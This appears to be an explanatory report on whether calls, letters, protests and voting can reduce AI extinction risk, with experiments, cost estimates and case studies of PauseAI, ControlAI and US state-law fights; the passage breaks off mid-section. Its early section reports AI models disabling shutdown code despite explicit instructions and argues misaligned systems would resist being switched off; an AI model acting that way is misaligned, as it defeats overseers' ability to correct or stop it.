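# Can ordinary citizens meaningfully reduce AI extinction risk through calls, protests and voting?

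## What are citizens asked to do about AI extinction risk, and who doubts that it helps?

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. For most of the past decade, the people who worried about it tried to persuade AI companies, universities and governments. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that effort, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). This is the inside game, which means seeking influence through expert advice, private briefings, government posts or work within AI companies.

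Since 2023, several organisations have turned to the outside game, which works through public opinion, mass contact with legislators, protest and elections. Most want to pause the development of the most capable AI systems, usually under an international agreement. Some people who play the inside game think a popular movement would do more harm than good.

### Why some experts fear extinction

The fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Developers train modern AI systems on data and graded tasks rather than writing their aims line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from a system's inner workings what it will pursue in a new situation. A system whose aims differ from the intended ones would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot finish a task once it is off, and a system far more capable than its overseers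 might succeed. Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies how AI can evade control, described a small-scale case on *For Humanity*, The AI Risk Network's podcast about extinction risk. He said that models working through maths problems found and disabled the code that would shut down their machine, and that a meaningful share of the time they did so despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

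The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole human species. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites a figure that 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important. Both can be true, because a researcher may take the problem seriously and still doubt that extinction is near.

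### What the campaigns ask of the public

The smallest thing citizens are asked to do is talk about the risk. John Sherman, a former journalist and Peabody Award winner, started the show *For Humanity* in late 2023 for listeners without a technical background. He puts the chance of catastrophe within two to five years at 75 to 80%. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired him to make the risk a topic of "kitchen-table" conversation. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the center reported that the show had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months. That figure may overstate how much attention the show gets. On The AI Risk Network's fundraising page, a commenter asked whether the channel had bought its views, given how few viewers clicked "like". The team replied that the ratio of likes to views varies widely and that it had recently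 prioritized reach.

By November 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum were discussing a report that the center had fired Sherman. In *dirk's quick takes*, a forum user attributed the report to the podcaster Liron Shapira, who said Sherman was fired for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the risk. Shapira co-hosts The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* with Sherman, so he is not a neutral source. One user called Sherman's comments "perilously close" to incitement, and another answered that they contained no call for violence. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced a new head of public engagement, Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta.

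Sherman now leads a nonprofit, GuardRailNow, and asks his listeners to do more than talk. In a March 2026 episode from a PauseAI training event in Brussels, he argued that laws and treaties alone will not be enough and that campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business. He sees local opposition to data centres as one way to do this. He judged that nothing the movement was doing was working fast enough.

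Signing a letter takes little more effort than talking. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it that month (Goudarzi, 2023), and the total later passed 30,000. No leading developer paused. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it made no specific demand.

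The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, but no country has adopted such a prohibition. The institute has since won unusually wide support for a more general declaration of AI policy priorities, including from Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. It also pays for online videos about AI safety, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

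Other groups ask supporters to contact their representatives. The British nonprofit ControlAI offers online tools for this in *How You Can Help* and estimates that an email, letter or call takes one to three minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* is a similar tool that looks up a visitor's federal and state representatives. A newer American group, Humans in Control, wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election.

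The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on the alignment problem, the technical question of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon explained that it had changed course in 2023. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction, and the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI therefore took up policy and communications alongside research, and its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It later described "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority.

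Its best-known product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, asks readers to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, because the organisers believe a small march can send the wrong message. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 had asked for updates. The pledge page's designer concedes in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that it is "not obvious that small protests do anything".

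PauseAI asks the most of citizens. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023, and it now has an organised presence in more than 15 countries. Its volunteers email and meet politicians, hold protests, hand out flyers and start local groups. PauseAI's current chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his colleague Matilda da Rui explain the reasoning in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on extinction risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her constituents write to her about other things. If those constituents had spent six months writing to her about AI, the same briefing would give her a position she could defend to colleagues. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a real member of that parliament, agreed with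 PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support.

Da Rui and Fournes do not claim that public pressure is sufficient. They list five conditions for a pause:

- a public mandate that makes signing politically rewarding
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
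- the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action

PauseAI expects to help with the mandate, the political will and the response to a crisis. It leaves elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy organisations. On this account, a movement can do its own work well and still fail if they fail at theirs.

### From a phone call to a lower risk

Most of these requests rest on the same theory of change, a campaign's account of the steps by which its actions lead to its goal:

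1. Citizens write, call, march or vote.
2. Legislators take a position in favour of limits on AI.
3. Governments adopt a binding law or treaty.
4. Developers change what they build.
5. The risk of extinction falls.

For a campaign to work, public pressure has to lead to a law or treaty, and that law or treaty has to make people safer. A campaign can achieve the first without the second. Legislators might respond to public concern with a law on deepfakes, which would do nothing about superintelligence. A strict national ban might stop development at home while it continues abroad, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a treaty.

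Other routes bypass part of the chain. PauseAI points out that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train advanced AI, that TSMC makes them, and that TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML. If one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. Sherman's idea of making unsafe AI unprofitable targets developers directly. Both routes could work without a treaty, but they require a company to give up a great deal of money.

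A worked example shows what the chain implies for one person. Every figure in it is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10%, and that a binding limit would cut it by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. Suppose also that 10,000 people, by calling, marching and voting, raise the chance of such a limit by 1 percentage point. The campaign then lowers the risk by 1% of 2 points:

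0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

Divided equally among 10,000 people, that is 2 in 100 million each. With about 8 billion people alive, each participant saves 160 lives in expectation.

The result sounds enormous, but it is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. The next table varies one or two of those guesses at a time but keeps the 10,000 participants and the 10% starting risk fixed.

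| Assumption | Change in the chance of a limit | Effect of the limit on the risk | Expected lives saved per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | +1 point | −2 points | 160 |
| The campaign has a tenth of the influence | +0.1 points | −2 points | 16 |
| The law is weak | +1 point | −0.1 points | 8 |
| The law moves development to less careful developers | +1 point | +0.5 points | −40 |
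| The campaign causes a backlash | −1 point | −2 points | −160 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and whether a campaign helps or hurts is as uncertain as how large its effect is. A person who thinks a campaign is 60% likely to raise the chance of a limit by 1 percentage point, and 40% likely to lower it by the same amount, should expect a net gain of 0.2 points, which reduces the original figure of 160 lives to 32. Arguments about backlash therefore matter at least as much as arguments about turnout.

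Even in the starting case, the whole campaign lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.98%, a change that no one could observe. The benefit to a participant's own safety is negligible. One person's equal share of the effect cuts their own risk of death by 2 in 100 million, which is worth 20 cents at $10 million per life, roughly the value that US regulators use. The case for taking part therefore depends on counting everyone else's lives, as does the usual case for voting in a large election. Dividing the effect equally among participants is also a simplification. If legislators respond only once a campaign passes some size, most participants add nothing and a few account for the whole effect. The 100,000-person pledge makes such a threshold explicit, and people don't have to join a march that would fall short of it.

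### The case for the inside game, and the replies

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates who worked directly with policymakers for transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. None of these required a mass movement. The article, from late 2025, also reports that these gains were fragile, since President Trump had rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

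The AI policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He begins by arguing that useful policies change as the technology changes. A movement built two years earlier around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power used in training, would by then have been demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal in a week, but a movement's supporters commit themselves to a specific demand and can feel betrayed when it changes. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths, whereas extinction risk has no comparable measure.

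Da Rui and Fournes answer that a movement's supporters do not have to write policy. They say experts make the argument, and the public shows that voters care about it. They think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and they would support a better measure than a pause if one emerged. This answers the charge that amateurs draft bad laws, but it does not fully answer Leicht's point about incentives. A legislator can satisfy voters who ask only for "AI regulation" with a law that has no bearing on extinction, and organisers may find it hard to redirect voters who ask only for a pause.

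Leicht's next concern is credibility. Officials listen to experts they consider serious, and few outsiders can tell one AI safety group from another, so the most visible protesters may come to represent them all. Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only while the public sees the two as clearly distinct. Shared donors make that unlikely in AI safety. The reported reason for Sherman's dismissal fits this worry, since his remarks became a problem for an organisation that also advises policymakers.

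Some organisers reply that access has drawbacks too. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI. Speaking to Shapira in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, she rejected the idea that safety-minded people should work inside Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as more cautious than its rivals: "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Her colleague Felix de Simone told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned from Exxon not to let an industry set the narrative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, makes a milder criticism. He sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. These criticisms show that concern for the credibility Leicht wants to protect can discourage people from asking for a pause at all, though they don't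 show that advisers achieve nothing.

Another dispute is over whether organising letters and protests weakens them as a signal to politicians. Leicht and PauseAI agree that the signal works, because a legislator who hears from 5,000 people cares less about those votes than about the much larger number who may feel the same way. Leicht gives popular opposition much of the credit for the Senate's rejection of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and believes it worked because senators thought it was spontaneous. Once donors pay to organise the public, Leicht argues, opponents can dismiss every call as manufactured, including the sincere ones. Da Rui and Fournes think the signal is valuable because of the effort behind it. People took time to find their representative and think about what to write, and they will remember the issue at the next election. On that view, organisation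 strengthens the message. The disagreement is partly about an empirical question, whether legislators discount contact that they know a campaign has arranged.

Mass movements also simplify and polarise. Arguments about losing control of AI have not caught on widely by themselves, so Leicht expects that organisers will draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and that those causes will then take over the agenda. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people who understand the situation poorly. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks polarisation has already begun. She blames the money flowing to both camps, and says policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against.

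Organisers take this seriously but disagree about the remedy. De Simone wants bipartisan messages and a group open to anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their reasons. PauseAI lets its national chapters run their own campaigns but can withdraw their right to use its name, and it refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster violence. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends taking part in the politics of AI treaties and licensing but avoiding all unrelated issues. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* instead favours going to unions, churches and town halls, and working with movements that share only some of AI safety's goals. This broader approach would probably reach more people but carry a greater risk of the drift that Leicht describes. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at Social Change Lab, says many technical and policy specialists underestimate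 how well the public can follow a complex subject.

A further argument is that technical work is necessary under any law. A pause gives researchers time but does not itself make AI safe, and a treaty needs some way to verify that nobody is breaking it. When MIRI announced its new strategy, one commenter predicted that it would gain little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". MIRI's answer, in Bourgon's post, is that research is unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slow development, and that the institute would continue some research anyway. The trade-off between research and advocacy is real for donors and for people able to do the research, but it hardly applies to a nurse or an accountant with five minutes to call a legislator.

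Much of the debate is therefore about how to combine the two approaches. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that lasting movements need ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. They see PauseAI as the organiser, and ControlAI and MIRI as reformers who draft and explain policy. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, points to the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. Ending the trade took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, and abolishing slavery itself took about three decades more. Some people expect superintelligence within a few years, which would leave much less time for a similar campaign.

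Leicht also sees a role for constituents. He would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking credibly for its own members. Artists could speak on copyright, unions on work, and young people through Encode, an advocacy group that has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such groups could press legislators on particular bills without tying every AI safety organisation to one movement. But they would have little reason to demand a pause, which PauseAI and MIRI consider the most important measure for preventing extinction.

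## Do calls and letters change what legislators do?

Leicht and PauseAI disagree about how much weight legislators give to contact that a campaign has arranged. In two field experiments, advocacy groups arranged for constituents to contact legislators whom researchers had chosen at random. Both experiments found that contact made legislators more likely to vote the way the group wanted. But these were state bills on smoking and bullying, and a national law to restrict AI would be much harder to pass.

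### Two experiments on state legislators

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published the first experiment in 2009. He worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted a smoke-free workplace law. He randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or control group, and the coalition's software sent supporters' emails only to the treatment group. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners by 50CAN, reports a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, by the researcher Michael Dickens, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails per legislator. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails stand out more than they would in a larger district.

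The second experiment used phone calls. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a bill to require every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. In *Call Your Legislator* (2014), Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole randomly assigned each of the state's 148 legislators a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and immediately connected those who were willing to their legislator so they could ask for a yes vote. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none. The study found no sign that 65 calls did more than 22, though it was too small to rule out a modest difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough.

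Neither estimate is precise. If a vote is close to even, a simple comparison of two equal groups has a margin of error of about 18 points with 120 legislators and 16 points with 148. Bergan and Cole narrowed this margin by balancing their groups for party, chamber and past votes, and Dickens reports that both results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The true effects could still be much smaller than 20 and 12 points. Significant results from small experiments tend to be overestimates, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance.

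Taken at face value, a 12-point effect means that a campaign contacting 40 legislators would gain about five extra votes (40 × 0.12 = 4.8). At 22 calls per legislator, that would take 880 calls, or roughly 180 per extra vote. The New Hampshire figures imply only 15 emails per extra vote. Five extra votes change the outcome only when a bill would otherwise fail narrowly.

Legislators also talk to each other, which complicates such experiments. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) re-examined a study in which New Mexico legislators changed their votes after receiving reports of their constituents' views. The original analysis had not allowed for legislators sharing those reports. If contacted legislators in New Hampshire or Michigan passed the message on, some of the control group heard it too, and simply comparing the two groups probably understates the effect.

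More recent evidence from New Hampshire is less encouraging. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared online testimony from 2025 with later House committee votes and found that they agreed about half the time. This was not an experiment, and the testimony may have changed some minds even when the committee voted the other way. But it suggests that clicking a button to register an opinion puts little pressure on legislators.

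### From a state legislature to Congress

A few calls are much harder to notice in Congress. Dickens found that members received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and he thinks the figure may be 3,000 today. At that rate, 22 calls over two weeks would be less than half a percent of the contacts a member receives. The political scientist Michael Neblo told Congress that one in seven citizens eligible to vote had contacted their representative in the past year (Neblo 2025, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*), which is tens of thousands of people in a House district.

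The Michigan bill also faced weaker opposition than a binding limit on AI would. Its opponents included a conservative Christian group, but AI companies would spend far more money fighting a limit on their most valuable products. The bill got little media coverage, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expected smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, where legislators already know what their party and donors want.

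Constituents have sometimes helped to win such a fight. In 1987 the political scientists Linda Fowler and Ronald Shaiko described a campaign over Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste, funded partly by taxes on oil and chemical companies. In 1985 the House replaced a strong bill with a much weaker one. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, then mobilised members in more than 200 districts, and after five months of pressure the House passed a stronger version by 391 to 33. Without a control group, nobody can say how many of those votes the letters won. The House had backed a similar bill the year before, so the campaign was recovering earlier support.

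Lobbyists may also be less persuasive than people assume. *Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no significant effect on legislators' positions. Dickens notes that the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, whereas professional lobbying depends on long relationships.

Dickens has made the most explicit estimate of what messages to legislators can achieve. He started with effects smaller than those in the two experiments and used congressional records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would reverse a result. He then scaled up from a medium-sized state to the whole country by population, and doubled the number of messages because Congress gets more attention and more advocacy of other kinds. His results were:

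| Legislature | Messages to change one outcome (median) | Cost (median) | 90% interval for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The cost is mostly the value of volunteers' time, at about $26 per message to Congress. Dickens assumed the volunteers earn more than average and write each letter themselves. Form letters take about a tenth of the time but are probably less persuasive. He also warned that the model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, so it doesn't imply that two million letters would be enough to pass a law.

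The doubling is the weakest assumption for AI. It has to account for the industry's lobbying, the influence of party leaders and the competition for members' attention. If the right multiplier were 10 instead of 2, the median would rise to 11 million messages. The model also covers only bills that reach a vote, and most bills in Congress never do. Dickens would nonetheless pay $58 million for a federal version of the AI safety laws in California or New York, and would rather spend $30 million on that than on more alignment research. That judgement depends on how much such a law would lower extinction risk, which his model does not estimate.

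Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, reports that more than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers by January 2026. Dickens notes that ControlAI's form letter raises concern about extinction in general rather than asking for a vote on a particular bill. If all the messages had instead gone to Congress about a single bill, Dickens's model would give a 7 or 8% chance of changing the result.

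### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI relies mainly on its own staff. In late 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians it had no prior connection to. About three employees offered each parliamentarian a briefing on extinction risk, asked them to sign a public statement, and then encouraged those who signed to act in Parliament.

The fullest account of the results is an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by a user named lgonza. It is not independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The authors disclose this, and they took many of their figures from ControlAI.

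They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing.

Signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commits a politician to less than the campaign's name might suggest. The statement notes that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a ban or a pause, so a politician could sign it and later support a law that required only safety tests.

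Ordinary citizens played a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and the assessment credits these with 5 to 10 signatures. That is at least 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings. The gap narrows if the measure is time:

| | Constituents' emails | Briefings by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per signature | 1,000–2,000 | about 2 |
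| Hours per signature | 17–100 | about 65 |

The first estimate of hours uses ControlAI's figure of one to three minutes per message. The second divides three people's 16 months of full-time work by the number of signatures not credited to emails. It leaves out the cost of building a mailing list and the work of other staff. On these rough numbers, emails are not an obvious waste of volunteers' time, and people who could never get a meeting can send them. But the figure of 5 to 10 signatures is an estimate made without a control group. Emails may also have persuaded some politicians to accept a briefing, in which case the emails deserve some of the credit for later signatures.

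Other British campaigns show that letters can do more on a larger scale. The assessment compares ControlAI with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005 and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. A total of 412 MPs signed a supporting parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. But the campaign had more than 120 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations, and politicians already broadly accepted that climate change was a problem. Zero Hour, a later climate campaign that also relies on constituents, has gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, but its bill has not passed.

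ControlAI also has much less access to ministers than its opponents do. According to the assessment, ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, so support from backbenchers may achieve little without support from ministers.

### From signatures to bills

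ControlAI's supporters have introduced legislation, which is more than most public campaigns on AI have achieved. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI advised on and calls a "kill switch", would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The House had not considered it by May. This power might help in some emergencies, but it would not apply to the American and Chinese data centres where companies train most of the leading models.

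Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences, restrict precursor technologies, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The last provision probably matters most for extinction risk, since most leading developers are abroad.

The bill is unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in its favour, but the government said it did not support it (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data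 centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a leading model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Developers who train on unlicensed work risk being sued, which is different from a ban.

The campaign has had a clearer effect on what Parliament debates. Lord Fairfax, who signed ControlAI's statement, secured a Lords debate in January 2026 and asked ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (Hansard (2026)). Another signatory, Ben Lake, was to lead the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, according to Davies (2026).

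Eleven days later Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

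Some facts fit the idea that ControlAI contributed. The September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and Sobel separately asked for AI safety to be part of the presidency. Soon afterwards, Burnham told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but before Burnham became Prime Minister.

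None of this shows that the campaign caused the statement. The G20 presidency was an obvious opportunity for any prime minister interested in AI. Breese describes other pressures that autumn, including cyberattacks by AI agents on government bodies in three countries and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports that Parliament's human rights committee had also asked for a comprehensive AI bill. Burnham also stopped short of what ControlAI wants, since he did not endorse a ban on superintelligence and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Years of briefings, letters and debates plausibly made his position easier to take, but there is no direct evidence that they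 did.

ControlAI's work in North America is newer. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Over a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 employees briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)). The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks a ban has little chance of passing in a Congress whose Republican majority supports rapid AI development.

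### The fight over state AI laws

The most prominent American case in which public pressure may have changed AI policy involved opposition to a proposed federal limit on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Overriding or blocking state laws with a federal law on the same subject is called preemption, and this bill would have done so without creating any federal AI rules to replace them.

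Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to apply through conditions on federal broadband money. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear he had lost.

PauseAI US was among the groups that asked supporters to contact Congress about the moratorium. The effect of those calls is hard to isolate, because nobody assigned them at random and many people with more influence were making the same demand. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. They objected partly because the moratorium would have taken away their states' powers. Child-safety groups feared that it would protect harmful chatbots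 and sexual deepfakes. Musicians wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers from unauthorised AI copies of their voices.

On 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She withdrew her support the next day because she thought the exemptions were too weak, and led the amendment that removed the moratorium. The timing suggests that child-safety advocates and the music industry mattered more than the general volume of calls. Constituents may still have had an indirect effect, since governors and senators also care what voters think, and Blackburn announced a run for governor five weeks later. Leicht reasonably gives popular opposition much of the credit, but the vote doesn't show how much it deserves.

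Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. President Trump called for a single federal standard, and House leaders looked for a way to add one to the annual defence bill. Attorneys general from 36 jurisdictions objected, as did some Republican governors, and in early December the leaders gave up on adding it to the bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order also called for a proposal to Congress.

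In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations, asking Congress to override state laws on AI development but leave states free to enforce general laws on child protection and fraud. Blackburn released her own draft, which combined preemption with protections for children and artists. Neither document would have legal force unless Congress acted on it.

Extinction played little visible part in the opposition. The attorneys general wrote mainly about scams, deepfakes and harm to children, and Blackburn spoke of children, creators and conservatives. Some callers were certainly worried about extinction, and they helped to keep states free to regulate the most advanced systems. But their allies mostly had other goals, and the 2026 proposals offered them much of what they wanted. If child-safety groups and musicians accept such a bargain, the coalition left to defend state laws on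 extinction risk will be much smaller than the one that won in 2025.

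## Do protests, blockades and hunger strikes help or backfire?

Marching takes more time than writing a letter, and it can annoy the public as well as persuade it. The best studies suggest that large peaceful protests win votes and that violent ones lose them. AI marches have been peaceful but small, so those studies are only a rough guide to their effects.

### What research on protest has found

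Protests tend to happen where people already support the cause, so a link between protests and later votes is weak evidence that the protests changed votes. Some researchers get around this by comparing counties where it rained on the day of a national protest with counties where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so if the rainy counties later vote differently, their smaller protests are the likely reason.

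Dickens, who also made the estimates for letters to legislators, reviewed five studies of this kind in 2025. One of the strongest, by Madestam and colleagues (2013), covers the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. In counties where it rained that day, the Republican vote share was later about 1.6 percentage points lower. The researchers repeated the test with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none predicted the vote as strongly.

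| Protest | Change linked to the protest | Dickens's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party rallies, 2009 | +1.6 points in Republican vote share | High quality |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | +0.9 points in pro-environment opinion (not statistically significant) | High quality |
| Women's March, 2017 | +2.5 points in vote share for women | Medium quality |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | +2.7 points in Democratic vote share | Left out of his average |
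| Violent protests, 1960s | −5.6 points in Democratic vote share among white voters | Medium quality |

Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because rain also seemed to predict the vote in most of its comparison periods, including one a month before the protests. The average effect of the other three peaceful protests was 1.6 points. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, so he also added an imaginary null result for each real one, which lowered the average to 0.8 points and left it barely significant.

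He is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. He discloses that he has donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. The three protests in his average were nationwide American events with very large turnouts and fairly mainstream aims. A march of a few hundred people in London for a worldwide halt to AI development is far smaller and has a much less mainstream aim.

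The evidence that protests change laws is weaker. In a 2022 review, Social Change Lab had medium confidence that protest movements can shift votes by 2 to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%, but low confidence in their effects on policy, where the evidence was mixed. The review also concentrated on unusually influential movements, and Social Change Lab thinks most movements achieve little.

One explanation is that protest affects what politicians discuss more than what they decide. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* cites several studies that fit this pattern, though the fund pays for climate protests and so has an interest in the answer. During the Vietnam War, according to McAdam and Su (2002), large demonstrations led Congress to vote on the war more often but did not make it more likely to vote for peace. Disruptive protests, some of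 them violent, had roughly the opposite effect, leading to fewer votes on the war but more support for peace. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 1960s result in the table, and it comes from an observational study of one war.

The fund also cites a 2010 research survey by Amenta and colleagues, in which 50 of 54 movements had some success. Movements did worse on military matters and when a lot of money or political power was at stake, all of which advanced AI involves.

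### How radical groups affect moderate ones

Leicht worries that the most visible protesters will discredit everyone else who works on AI safety. The best-known real-world test of this radical flank effect involved Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its members disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for about a week. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after.

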